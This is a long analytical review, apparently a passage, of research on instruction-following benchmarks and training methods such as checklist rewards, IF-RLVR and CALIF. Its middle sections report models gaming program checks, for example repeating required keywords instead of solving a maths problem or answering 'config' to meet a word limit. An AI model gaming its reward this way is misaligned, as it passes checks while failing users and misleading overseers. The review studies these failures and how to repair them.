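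The checklist itself seems to be responsible. When the same judge instead gave each answer a single overall score, training on those scores lowered strict IFEval accuracy to 68.9%, InFoBench to 76.1% and AlpacaEval to 28.8. Checklists written from the request alone, without looking at failed answers, gave the same gain on InFoBench but lowered strict IFEval accuracy to 69.5%.

Skywork predicts preferences better than the checklists do, picking the preferred answer on 89.9% of RewardBench's harder chat questions, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. Using it as the training reward also produced larger gains on AlpacaEval and slightly larger ones on Arena-Hard. Each reward mostly improved scores on the kind of test it resembled, so the claim in the study's title holds for constraint tests but not for preference tests.

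Checklists also worked less well on the base model. FollowBench rose to 51.7%, less than the 55.8% from SFT, and Arena-Hard didn't improve. Leaving out the checking programs raised the base model's scores to 55.3% on FollowBench and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, but lowered the instruct version's FollowBench score from 75.3% to 73.8%. A method that improves a tuned model may be a poor way to tune a base model.

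### Differences that may be noise

Training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different results, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on their 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, and the runs averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 over all their tests. They kept the best of the three runs, so part of the released model's score is due to luck. Scores on a single test can vary more than an average.

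The checklist researchers list one score per method and note that their models showed "moderate variance on IFEval", so the difference of one prompt is not meaningful, and Skywork's two-point loss on FollowBench could easily be chance. Its 4.5-point loss on strict IFEval would also be uncertain on its own, but all four ways of scoring answers without a checklist lowered strict accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 points, which makes chance less likely. The widening gap between strict and loose scores is more reliable still, because both scores come from the same answers. The largest changes, such as the base model's fall from 19.6 to 8.8 on Arena-Hard, are much larger than reruns of this kind would produce.

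### Tülu 3 stage by stage

Ai2 published a version of its Tülu 3 models from each stage of training, so anyone can see which stage changed which score. All three sizes start from Llama 3.1 base models. The IFEval figures are prompt-level loose accuracy and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
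| 8B, AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70B, IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 405B, IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| 405B, AlpacaEval | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO added 19 to 23 points on AlpacaEval at every model size. On IFEval, it added eight points to the smallest model's score but only half a point to the 70B model's. The last stage, reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, added between 0.2 and 1.6 points on either test. After SFT alone, the 70B model was already close to its final IFEval score but had only about half its final AlpacaEval score, so SFT would look much less effective if judged by AlpacaEval alone.

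The SFT and DPO stages used different data as well as different methods, so these results don't show that, in general, SFT teaches constraints and DPO teaches people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly by repeating SFT on the 8B model, leaving out one part of the data each time.

| SFT data | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 12.4 |
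| Without WildChat | 70.1 | 7.5 |
| Without the "persona" data | 53.6 | 13.5 |
| Without maths data | 70.6 | 12.0 |

Removing WildChat's real conversations cut the AlpacaEval score by two-fifths and hardly affected IFEval. Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points and hardly affected AlpacaEval. The persona data are synthetic tasks that GPT-4o wrote from the point of view of many invented people. Most are maths and coding problems, but 29,980 are requests with checkable constraints, about 3% of the whole SFT set. Removing all the maths data lowered the IFEval score by only two points, so the constraint requests are probably responsible for most of the 19-point fall.

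Lambert and colleagues built those requests from IFEval's own 25 constraint types, starting from one or two hand-written examples of each. They also searched their training data for text copied from the tests by looking for shared runs of eight tokens, but such a search can't find new prompts that use the same types of constraint. The 8B model's high IFEval scores therefore reflect practice on the test's constraint types. The version that reached 81.1% after DPO is probably the one that scored only 25.5% on IFBench.

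Practice of this kind could also explain some of the 42-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version. SFT on WildChat, which is not built around IFEval's constraints, added only three points. Checking this would require Alibaba's data, but developers normally kept such data private at the time. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Arena had public data for this stage of training.

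### Partway between base and instruct

Tuning is also something that can be partly undone. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, took 18 open models and mixed the weights of each base version with those of its tuned version:

W(λ) = W_base + λ × (W_instruct − W_base)

The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. Mixing needs no further training, so the researchers could try nine values of λ for each model. They ran every mixture on 21 standard language tasks, such as classifying text or extracting an answer from a passage, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

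None of the 18 models did best on these tasks when fully tuned. Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 when tuned and 61.9 halfway between the two. İrsoy and colleagues point out that tuning encourages long, conversational answers, while many of these tasks need a short, exact one. On AlpacaEval, however, the mixtures that did best on the standard tasks scored 0.9 to 16.6 points below the fully tuned models. Some large models could avoid most of this loss. For Llama 2 70B, a mixture with λ = 0.625 was 5.9% better than the tuned model on the standard tasks and at most 1% worse on AlpacaEval, both in relative terms.

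İrsoy and colleagues describe the downside as a loss of instruction-following ability, which they define as "the model's ability to answer open-ended questions from users". They measured it only with AlpacaEval. A model that gives shorter answers might well lose comparisons on AlpacaEval and still keep to word limits and required formats as well as before, or better. Running the same mixtures on IFEval would show whether constraint following rises steadily with λ or, like few-shot performance, peaks before tuning is complete.

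## Training experiments: rewarding constraints that a program can check

Rewarding answers that passed a program's checks added little to Tülu 3's IFEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, developed the idea much further with a method they call IF-RLVR. It raised constraint scores substantially but made the answers worse in other ways.

### From request to reward

Pyatkin and colleagues built the training prompts by taking ordinary requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and appending up to six constraints to each. They used a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types that doesn't overlap with IFBench. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

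During training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A program checks every constraint in every answer, and the answer's reward is a sum:

Reward = Σᵢ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the result of the program's check on constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ let some constraints count more than others. The sum does not depend on whether the answer does the task.

The update uses Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, give the usual formula for an answer's advantage:

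Advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a prompt has three constraints, each worth one point, and four answers meet none, one, two and three of them. The mean reward is 1.5, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two better answers more likely and the two worse ones less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore look for prompts of medium difficulty. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) drops any prompt that the model already passes more than 80% of the time, and any that a stronger model fails four times in a row.

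The same checks can also sort answers into pairs for DPO. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. The difference was much smaller on IFBench, where GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO scored 29.3%.

### What helped on new constraints

Training on several constraints per prompt worked better than training on one. The best results came from prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's have at most two.

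Training on more types of constraint also helped. Adding IFEval's own types to the 29 in IFTrain raised the IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench. When Pyatkin and colleagues left groups of constraints out of training, the IFEval score fell most without the length or keyword constraints. Leaving out the letter case or format constraints barely changed the score, so training on other constraints seems to be enough for some skills but not for others.

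Models trained on a wider range of values that included the test's also did about as well as models trained on exactly the test's range, and often better. Pyatkin and colleagues measured this on IFEval, so it is evidence about new values of familiar constraints, not about new types of constraint.

They also compared base models with tuned ones as starting points. The table gives scores after IF-RLVR.

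| Model family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The base models did slightly worse than the tuned models on IFEval and better on IFBench. However, the base models used a template that made them reason before answering, while the tuned models kept their own templates, so the reasoning may account for the whole advantage on IFBench. The trained base models were also poor assistants. The one trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base scored 53.7% on IFBench, higher than GPT-4.1, but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval.

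### Higher constraint scores, worse answers

The main experiment started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after its DPO stage, which already answered ordinary requests fairly well.

| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

Pyatkin and colleagues describe the drop in other test scores as slight, which is fair for maths and general knowledge but not for AlpacaEval, where the model lost more than a third of its score. On IFBench, accuracy improved most for constraints on words, such as alphabetical order, rising from 7.0% to 48.1%.

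When GPT-4.1 again rated answers without seeing the constraints, it rated the model higher before IF-RLVR training than after, on both IFEval and IFBench. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because an answer that obeys an odd constraint will often look worse to a judge that hasn't seen the constraint.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the training on Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each trained with and without reasoning. They grouped the answers by whether they passed the program's checks before and after training. The judge's quality rating fell by an average of 2.05 points on a ten-point scale where the old answer failed and the new one passed, and by 1.26 points where both passed. Because the old answers in the second group had also obeyed the constraints, obeying them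 can't explain the whole drop in quality.

### Passing without answering

Pyatkin and colleagues report an extreme failure on a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer must have at least 972 words and six highlighted sections, use the word "interview" at least five times, and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model just repeats these five words in bold, which satisfies every constraint if done enough times, and does not attempt the maths.

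Other models learned to write very short answers. In *LIFT* (2026), the median answer from Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 114 words to 18 during 390 steps of training on IFTrain. By the end, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned a reward of at least 0.8 out of 1. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before IF-RLVR, it gave a short, sensible explanation within the limit, which the judge rated 7 out of 10. After IF-RLVR, it answered only "config".

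Minimum counts make repetition pay, while upper limits and prohibitions favour very short answers, like the dummy answer "AAA" on IFEval.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured this behaviour with "trip wires", requests designed to provoke shortcuts. For example, a request for a blog title in double angle brackets tests whether a model just prints the word "title" inside them. Other shortcuts include dummy list entries and strings such as "p p p". When the reward came from program checks alone, the share of trip wires on which the model took a shortcut peaked at 65.7%. The rate would be lower in ordinary use, where requests aren't designed to provoke shortcuts.

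Released models have the problem as well. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models trained with reinforcement learning on maths, code, general chat and instruction following. Yoon and colleagues compared three of these models with their earlier DPO versions. All three met more of IFBench's constraints after reinforcement learning but gave worse answers. Yoon and colleagues also found a case in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model from 2026. When told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". IFBench's program passed this answer, but three judge models gave it an average of 2 out of 10. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint had scored 9.33.

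### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair the reward by adding a second opinion. The final reward depends on a reward model's score S as well as the constraint reward V:

- V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V, if V is 0 or lower

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraints gets no bonus, however good it is.

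The resulting model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. It avoided most of the AlpacaEval loss but kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. The two runs differed in other ways, such as the number of answers sampled per prompt, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

The size of the bonus may be part of the problem. If each constraint is worth one point, an answer that meets two out of three and has a high S gets 3 points, while one that meets all three and has a low S gets only 2.5. The model can therefore earn more by dropping a constraint if that gets it a high score from the reward model. A smaller bonus might have kept more of the gain.

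### Adding judges and rubrics

A judge can check just the constraints that code can't, rather than rate the whole answer. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else, such as style and content. The code and the judge each give the answer a 0 or a 1, and the reward is the average. The researchers wrote most of the constraints by describing features of existing answers to each request, so at least one reasonable answer already meets those constraints and impossible combinations are rare.

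| Starting model | IFEval, strict | FollowBench, soft rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 68.4 → 84.5 | 62.0 → 68.6 | 7.9 → 22.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 → 75.6 | 53.9 → 61.0 | 16.6 → 15.5 |

The trade-off almost disappears here, but the test was easier because neither model had been through DPO. The finished Tülu 3, which had, scored 39.9 on AlpacaEval in the same study. Pyatkin and colleagues' model lost gains it had made from DPO, whereas Peng and colleagues' Tülu model had no such gains to lose. Running VerIF on the DPO version would be a stricter test.

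The judge contributed a lot to the result. When Peng and colleagues removed it and rewarded only the code checks, training lowered Tülu's score on the constraint benchmark CFBench from 63 to 59, while the full method raised it to 72. However, more than three-quarters of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so the code-only reward did not cover most of the constraints in each prompt.

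Guo and colleagues also asked a judge whether each answer fulfilled the purpose of the request, and rewarded an answer only if it passed this check and all the others. The check cut the trip-wire rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A model trained without it often took shortcuts but reached 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the four models trained with it, which scored between 80.2% and 87.4%. With the check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gained 11 points on IFEval and four on FollowBench, and its score on a version of MT-Bench hardly changed.

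Rubric rewards use a judge for every requirement. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick this way, giving a reward of 1 only for answers that satisfied the whole rubric. Its average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when training gave partial credit for each satisfied item. Its IFEval score stayed at about 90% with the all-or-nothing reward. They report that the model stopped praising its own answers after they added two items to every rubric, one against odd additions such as self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence.

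Mehta and colleagues did give partial credit. They trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with rubrics written by experts, who first restated what the user wanted and why. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, which this user doesn't need. The model's AdvancedIF score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, although this comes from a single training run.

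Neither rubric study reports a preference test like AlpacaEval, so it is unclear whether the gains came with a loss of overall helpfulness. Hong and colleagues' method uses preference pairs for the constraints that need judgement and then program checks for the rest. They tested it only on constraint benchmarks, so its effect on overall helpfulness is also unknown.

Better training pairs can also help without a judge in the reward. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on constraints that code can check. Pairing passing answers with failing ones raised the IFEval score from 71.2% to 75.7% but lowered the FollowBench score from 50.9% to 46.2%. They then altered one constraint at a time and used answers to the altered request as the rejected answers. These pairs raised the FollowBench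 score to between 55.4% and 57.5%, depending on the source of the prompts. An answer to a slightly different request is usually a proper attempt at the task, so the model has to learn from the constraint itself.

### A bonus for plausible answers

Yoon and colleagues' own repair, CALIF, needs neither a judge nor a reward model. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y:

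log P(y | x, c) = log P(c | y, x) + log P(y | x) + a constant

The first term on the right measures how well the answer fits the constraints, and IF-RLVR uses the program's verdicts in its place. The second term, which IF-RLVR leaves out, is how likely the answer is given the request alone. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so including the second term would lower its score.

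Simply rewarding likelihood doesn't work, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When the researchers tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF instead sets a range for likelihood, using two answers that the model wrote before training. The lower limit is the likelihood of the answer to the request with its constraints, and the upper limit is the likelihood of the answer to the request alone. A new answer within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the range gets only its constraint reward, and an answer above it gets no reward.

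Averaged over the five settings, IF-RLVR raised the IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 and cut answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised IFBench to 34.6 and left quality at 4.59. The results for Tülu 3 8B on tests that use a judge show where the plain method does harm:

| Test | Before | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 27.7 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| FollowBench, hard rate | 65.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
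| ComplexBench, format and length | 51.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness and accuracy | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

IF-RLVR clearly improved scores only in the format row, which is closest to what its program checks. It did less damage to models that reason before answering. On FollowBench, Qwen3-4B with reasoning gained about a point.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge in place of the likelihood range. The answers were slightly better than CALIF's but met slightly fewer constraints. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model was much less useful. A penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's answer quality reduced the gain on IFBench from 19 points to less than one.

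### A real conflict or an incomplete reward

These repairs reduce the trade-off but don't fully eliminate it. Answer quality can stay the same, but constraint scores then rise much less. Pyatkin and colleagues' combined reward lost about three-quarters of the IFBench gain, and CALIF lost more than half.

One explanation is that the literal wording of a request and its purpose conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. The writer can use words such as "the" and "add" only once. No reward can remove that conflict, so a user who sets such a constraint has to accept a worse recipe.

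But most of the evidence points to an incomplete reward. The Tülu model lost 12 points on AlpacaEval, even though very few of its requests contain explicit constraints that could conflict with the task. The model that answered "config" had already written a good explanation within the limit. Quality also fell when the old and new answers both passed, but it didn't under CALIF.

The lower constraint scores after a repair are weaker evidence of a conflict than they seem. Some of IF-RLVR's gain came from answers like "config", which pass because they skip the task. A reward that discourages these answers will lower the score even if the model is just as good at meeting constraints in a real answer. A fairer measure would be the share of answers that meet every constraint and answer the request adequately. If CALIF matched IF-RLVR on that measure, its lower constraint score would not reflect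 a loss of anything users need.

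## An adapter study in which IFEval fell and FollowBench rose

Rewarding a model for passing a program's checks usually raises its IFEval score, even when its answers get worse. Zou's *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, from March 2026, reports that training labelled "instruction" lowered the IFEval score and raised a score on FollowBench. The published figures support much less than the title suggests, although the result looks like direct evidence that whether instruction tuning appears to help depends on the benchmark.

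### Adapters and their labels

Zou trained the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter consists of pairs of small matrices whose products act as corrections to the original weights. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *LoRA Without Regret* that one server can keep many adapters in memory and answer with any of them.

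People often choose an adapter by its label, and a label such as "instruction-tuned" implies that the model will follow instructions better. To test this, Zou trained separate adapters for instructions, numerical reasoning and a specialist domain, then ran them all on the same tests. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 to 1. Numeric match apparently counts an answer as correct if it contains the right number, whatever the surrounding text.

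| Adapter | Numeric match | IFEval, prompt-level | IFEval, instruction-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.306 | 0.179 | 0.271 |
| Instruction | 0.632 | 0.143 | 0.271 |
| Domain | 0.281 | 0.148 | 0.345 |

The instruction adapter raised numeric match by 50 points, far more than the adapter trained for numerical reasoning did, but lowered IFEval accuracy on both measures. Zou calls this kind of mismatch "capability drift".

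Zou also ran the instruction adapters for three models on IFBench and on the part of FollowBench that a program scores.

| Model | IFBench, without adapter | IFBench, with adapter | FollowBench rule score, without | FollowBench rule score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.143 | 0.116 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.139 | 0.119 | 4 | 4.5 |

Zou attributes the difference in results to how the tests define instruction following. IFBench and IFEval both require strict compliance that code can verify, while FollowBench "operationalizes a different notion". Zou treats the IFBench and FollowBench results as context and bases the main claim on IFEval.

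### Three prompts out of about 28

The instruction adapter's score of 0.143 can't come from a single run on all 541 IFEval prompts, because 77 passes would give 0.142 and 78 would give 0.144. But 7, 5 and 4 passes out of 28 give exactly the prompt-level scores in the first three rows of the table. Among sample sizes up to 200 prompts, only multiples of 28 fit all three scores.

The instruction-level scores support the same conclusion, since they match 15 and 13 constraints out of 48. 15/48 is 0.3125, halfway between 0.312 and 0.313, which would explain why the abstract gives the score as 0.313 and an appendix table gives it as 0.312.

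The domain adapter's score of 0.148 doesn't fit 28 prompts, but it matches 4 out of 27. Five per cent of IFEval's 541 prompts is 27.05, so software that limited each run to 5% of the benchmark might use 27 or 28 prompts, depending on how it rounded. These are inferences from rounded figures, and averages over several runs could produce the same numbers, but a subset of about 28 prompts is still much the simplest explanation.

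If that is right, the fall from 0.250 to 0.143 is a difference of three prompts. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a gap at least this large is about 0.5 if the adapter made no difference. That test assumes the two sets of answers are independent, but both versions of the model presumably answered the same prompts. A paired test would count only the prompts whose result changed. Even if the adapter caused three new failures and fixed none, which is the most favourable case for Zou's claim, the probability would be 0.25.

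The results on three prompts can easily change for other reasons. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all 541 prompts with its built-in reasoning on and then off. The weights were identical and the overall score differed by only 1.3 points, but 11.6% of the prompts switched between pass and fail, which would be about three prompts in a sample of 28.

The IFBench scores seem to come from a much larger sample. All six fit a test of 294 prompts, the number listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, while only one fits the 300 in the test file in Ai2's collection on Hugging Face. If the test had 294 prompts, the three models lost three, eight and six passes. Their combined passes fell from 119 to 102 out of 882, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time. All three models' scores fell, so there may be a small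 real decline, but the evidence for it is weak.

### A starting score of 25%

The model's score without an adapter is a bigger problem than the drop in IFEval. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Qwen3-8B's prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval as 85.0% with reasoning and 83.0% without. In Senthil Kumar's independent run, the model scored 73.75% with reasoning and 75.05% without.

A small sample can't explain the difference, because seven passes out of 28 are compatible with a true score of roughly 13% to 43%. Zou's IFBench scores before tuning are also low, at 12% to 14%, even though they seem to come from nearly the whole test. The sample run on the Stanford page passed 28% of the same number of prompts.

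Zou may have run or scored the models incorrectly. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, so a short output limit would cut off many responses before the answer. The software may also have scored the reasoning along with the answer, whereas Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning first. Zou may instead have used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has no instruction tuning, or left out the chat template. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.5% in the checklist study, close to Zou's figure.

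A fault of this kind might also explain the numeric result. A model could easily learn from general instruction data to answer briefly and directly, so that the number appears before any cut-off and where the scoring program can find it. It would be odd if the model learned more numerical reasoning from this data than from data chosen for that purpose. If this explanation is right, much of the "off-target" gain is an improvement in responding to requests, as the adapter's label suggests.

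Zou also uses "base" for any model without an adapter. Two of these models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were already instruction-tuned, and Alibaba's report gives them 75.0% and 71.2% on IFEval. Adding an adapter to either one tests the effect of further tuning, but can't show whether instruction tuning teaches a base model to follow instructions. Further tuning can do damage, as it did in the checklist study when a tuned model learned to imitate a larger one's answers. A fall like Zou's is therefore plausible, but these figures don't establish one.

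### The unexplained FollowBench score

It is unclear whether Zou's "rule mean" is FollowBench's hard rate, its soft rate, its count of consecutive levels passed or something else. It is not a typical overall score, since *Instructions are all you need* (2025) lists FollowBench scores between 56.1 and 63.8 for several models with about eight billion parameters. It also leaves out the instructions that need a judge, which are why some researchers use FollowBench. Li and colleagues, for example, chose FollowBench to test their method on instructions that code can't verify, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

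If the figures count consecutive levels passed, Qwen3-8B went from failing the first level of every request to passing four levels in a row. That would put it ahead of GPT-4, which averaged 3.3 levels in 2023. This is hard to believe of a model that passed only 11% of IFBench's prompts.

Percentages are more plausible. The smallest sample that can give exactly 4.5% is 200, and FollowBench has 200 example items. These are pattern-copying tasks that a program scores, and even capable chatbots can score close to zero on them. Jiang and colleagues found that LLaMA2-Chat-70B averaged 90.0% on style constraints and 0.5% on example items.

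This reading is also an inference. If it is right, the adapters raised the number of correct items from 0 to 8 for Qwen3-8B, from 0 to 4 for Qwen3-14B and from 8 to 9 for Llama. The increase for Qwen3-8B is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.007). But the model would still have failed 96% of the items, and learning to give shorter, plainer answers could account for the change.

This reading would also undermine part of Zou's explanation. A program scores the example items at least as strictly as it scores IFEval, so the two results can't show a contrast between strict compliance and a looser idea of following instructions. They would instead show a contrast between obeying stated conditions and copying a pattern.

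### The drift score

Zou summarises the mismatch between label and result in a single number:

Drift score = gain on the other task − gain on the intended task

The instruction adapter on Qwen3-8B had a gain of −0.107 on its intended task, prompt-level IFEval, and 0.499 on the other task, numeric match. Subtracting the IFEval gain from the numeric match gain gives a drift score of 0.606.

A positive drift score means only that the other task improved more than the intended one. If numeric match rises by 0.50 and IFEval by 0.10, the drift score is 0.40, even though the model is clearly better at IFEval and the adapter's label is accurate.

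This limits what we can learn from Zou's robustness table, which gives drift scores for 21 combinations of model, LoRA settings and stage of the study but doesn't list the two gains separately. Twenty scores are positive, ranging from 0.284 to 0.674, and one, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is −0.040. One Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score, 0.336, could mean a numeric gain of 0.436 and an IFEval gain of 0.100, or a numeric gain of 0.236 and an IFEval loss of 0.100. The positive scores are good evidence that numeric match usually gained more than IFEval, but they don't show how often IFEval failed to rise.

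The repeated runs also raise doubts about the size of the fall. Over five random seeds, with the same LoRA settings as the main result, Qwen3-8B had an average drift score of 0.511. If the average numeric gain was still 0.499, the average IFEval fall was only 0.012, or about a third of one prompt out of 28. This estimate is rough, because the numeric gain may well have varied between seeds. But the drift score's standard deviation across the five runs was 0.178, larger than the IFEval fall in the main result.

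Zou is more cautious in the abstract than in the title. The abstract describes the drift score as a compact summary, not a new metric, and concludes that labels "recurrently but not universally" fail to predict gains on IFEval.

### The warning about labels

Zou advises testing an adapter on several tasks before deploying it, because the label isn't enough to tell what has improved. This advice is sound even if the IFEval fall was due to chance, and other experiments, such as Han and Huang's with selected training data, support it better.

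*SciIF* (2026) gives a more dramatic example. The paper introduces a benchmark for whether scientific answers state things like their units and assumptions, and it reports that SFT on IFEval data lowered Qwen3-8B's average on three MMLU science subjects from 63.3% to 47.0%. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed the drop.

In the same study, IFEval scores rose rather than fell as they had in Zou's main result. SFT on the SciIF data raised Qwen3-8B's strict score from 80.4% to 81.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.2%. The starting score is close to Alibaba's own. The first gain is only about seven prompts and may be noise, but tuning this model doesn't have to lower its IFEval score.

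Zou is also still right that a model can improve on one test of instruction following without improving on another, though the checklist study's results for SFT on WildChat are much stronger evidence for this. We can't tell from Zou's results how much an instruction adapter changes IFEval scores, or even in which direction. Running both versions of Qwen3-8B on all 541 prompts would answer this with little compute, provided that the version without an adapter first scored near its published level. If the fall from 25.0% to 14.3% is real, it would then appear as a loss of about 58 prompts, far too many to attribute to chance.

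## Comparisons of finished models across tests and rewordings

Zou probably compared versions of Qwen3-8B on only about 28 IFEval prompts. Researchers usually compare finished models, the versions developers release once tuning is complete, on hundreds or thousands of prompts, so real disagreements between tests are easier to see. Some have also reworded the prompts to find out whether a model that passes with one wording passes with the others.

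### One benchmark with two rankings

ComplexIF, the benchmark on which Xu and colleagues compared three judges, has two parts. The rubric split contains the 1,471 tasks that the judges scored, with requirements such as keeping to a persona. The verifiable split contains 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints from IFBench that a program checks.

Most tasks are conversations. In the verifiable split, one model plays the user and introduces the constraints at different turns, while another writes the assistant's replies. The model being tested is given this conversation and writes only the last reply, which must meet every constraint stated so far. To weed out impossible tasks, Xu and colleagues had a strong model try each one up to eight times and kept only those where at least one attempt met all the constraints.

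The same seven of the 14 models lead on both splits, but in a different order.

| Model | Verifiable split, tasks passed | Rubric split, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% (1st) | 72.9% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% (2nd) | 70.9% (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% (3rd) | 76.5% (1st) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% (4th) | 64.0% (7th) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% (5th) | 65.3% (6th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% (6th) | 71.5% (3rd) |
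| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% (7th) | 69.7% (5th) |

A score near 27% on the verifiable split has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the models in fourth to seventh place are nearly tied. The reversal between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 is clearer, since Flash leads by 4.7 points on one split and trails by 5.6 on the other.

The paper gives two examples of such mistakes. In one verifiable task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the whole task. Under the system prompt in a rubric task, the assistant knew about social media only up to early 2023 and had to admit this when asked about later trends. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gave confident advice about hashtags for June 2024.

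The two splits are also difficult in different ways. Models met only 37.5% of the individual format constraints, so they often failed tasks that had just one. They satisfied 90.6% of the rubric items, but a task has nearly seven items on average, and missing one fails the whole task. In conversations of up to ten turns, models met constraints from the opening turn as often as recent ones, so the failures don't seem to come from forgetting earlier turns.

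Claude's first place on the rubric split is less secure than Gemini's on the verifiable split. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rubric tasks and the earlier replies in their conversations, and the solvability check kept only tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved at least once. It was also one of the three judges. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, Claude's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.6. No Gemini model helped build either split.

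### High correlations and close models

Although no model leads on both splits, Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. This is Spearman's rank correlation, which has a simple formula when there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, and n is the number of models. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0. With 14 models, the denominator is 2,730. If two tests gave the bottom nine models the same ranks but reversed the order of the top five, Σᵢ dᵢ² would be 40 and the correlation would still be 0.91.

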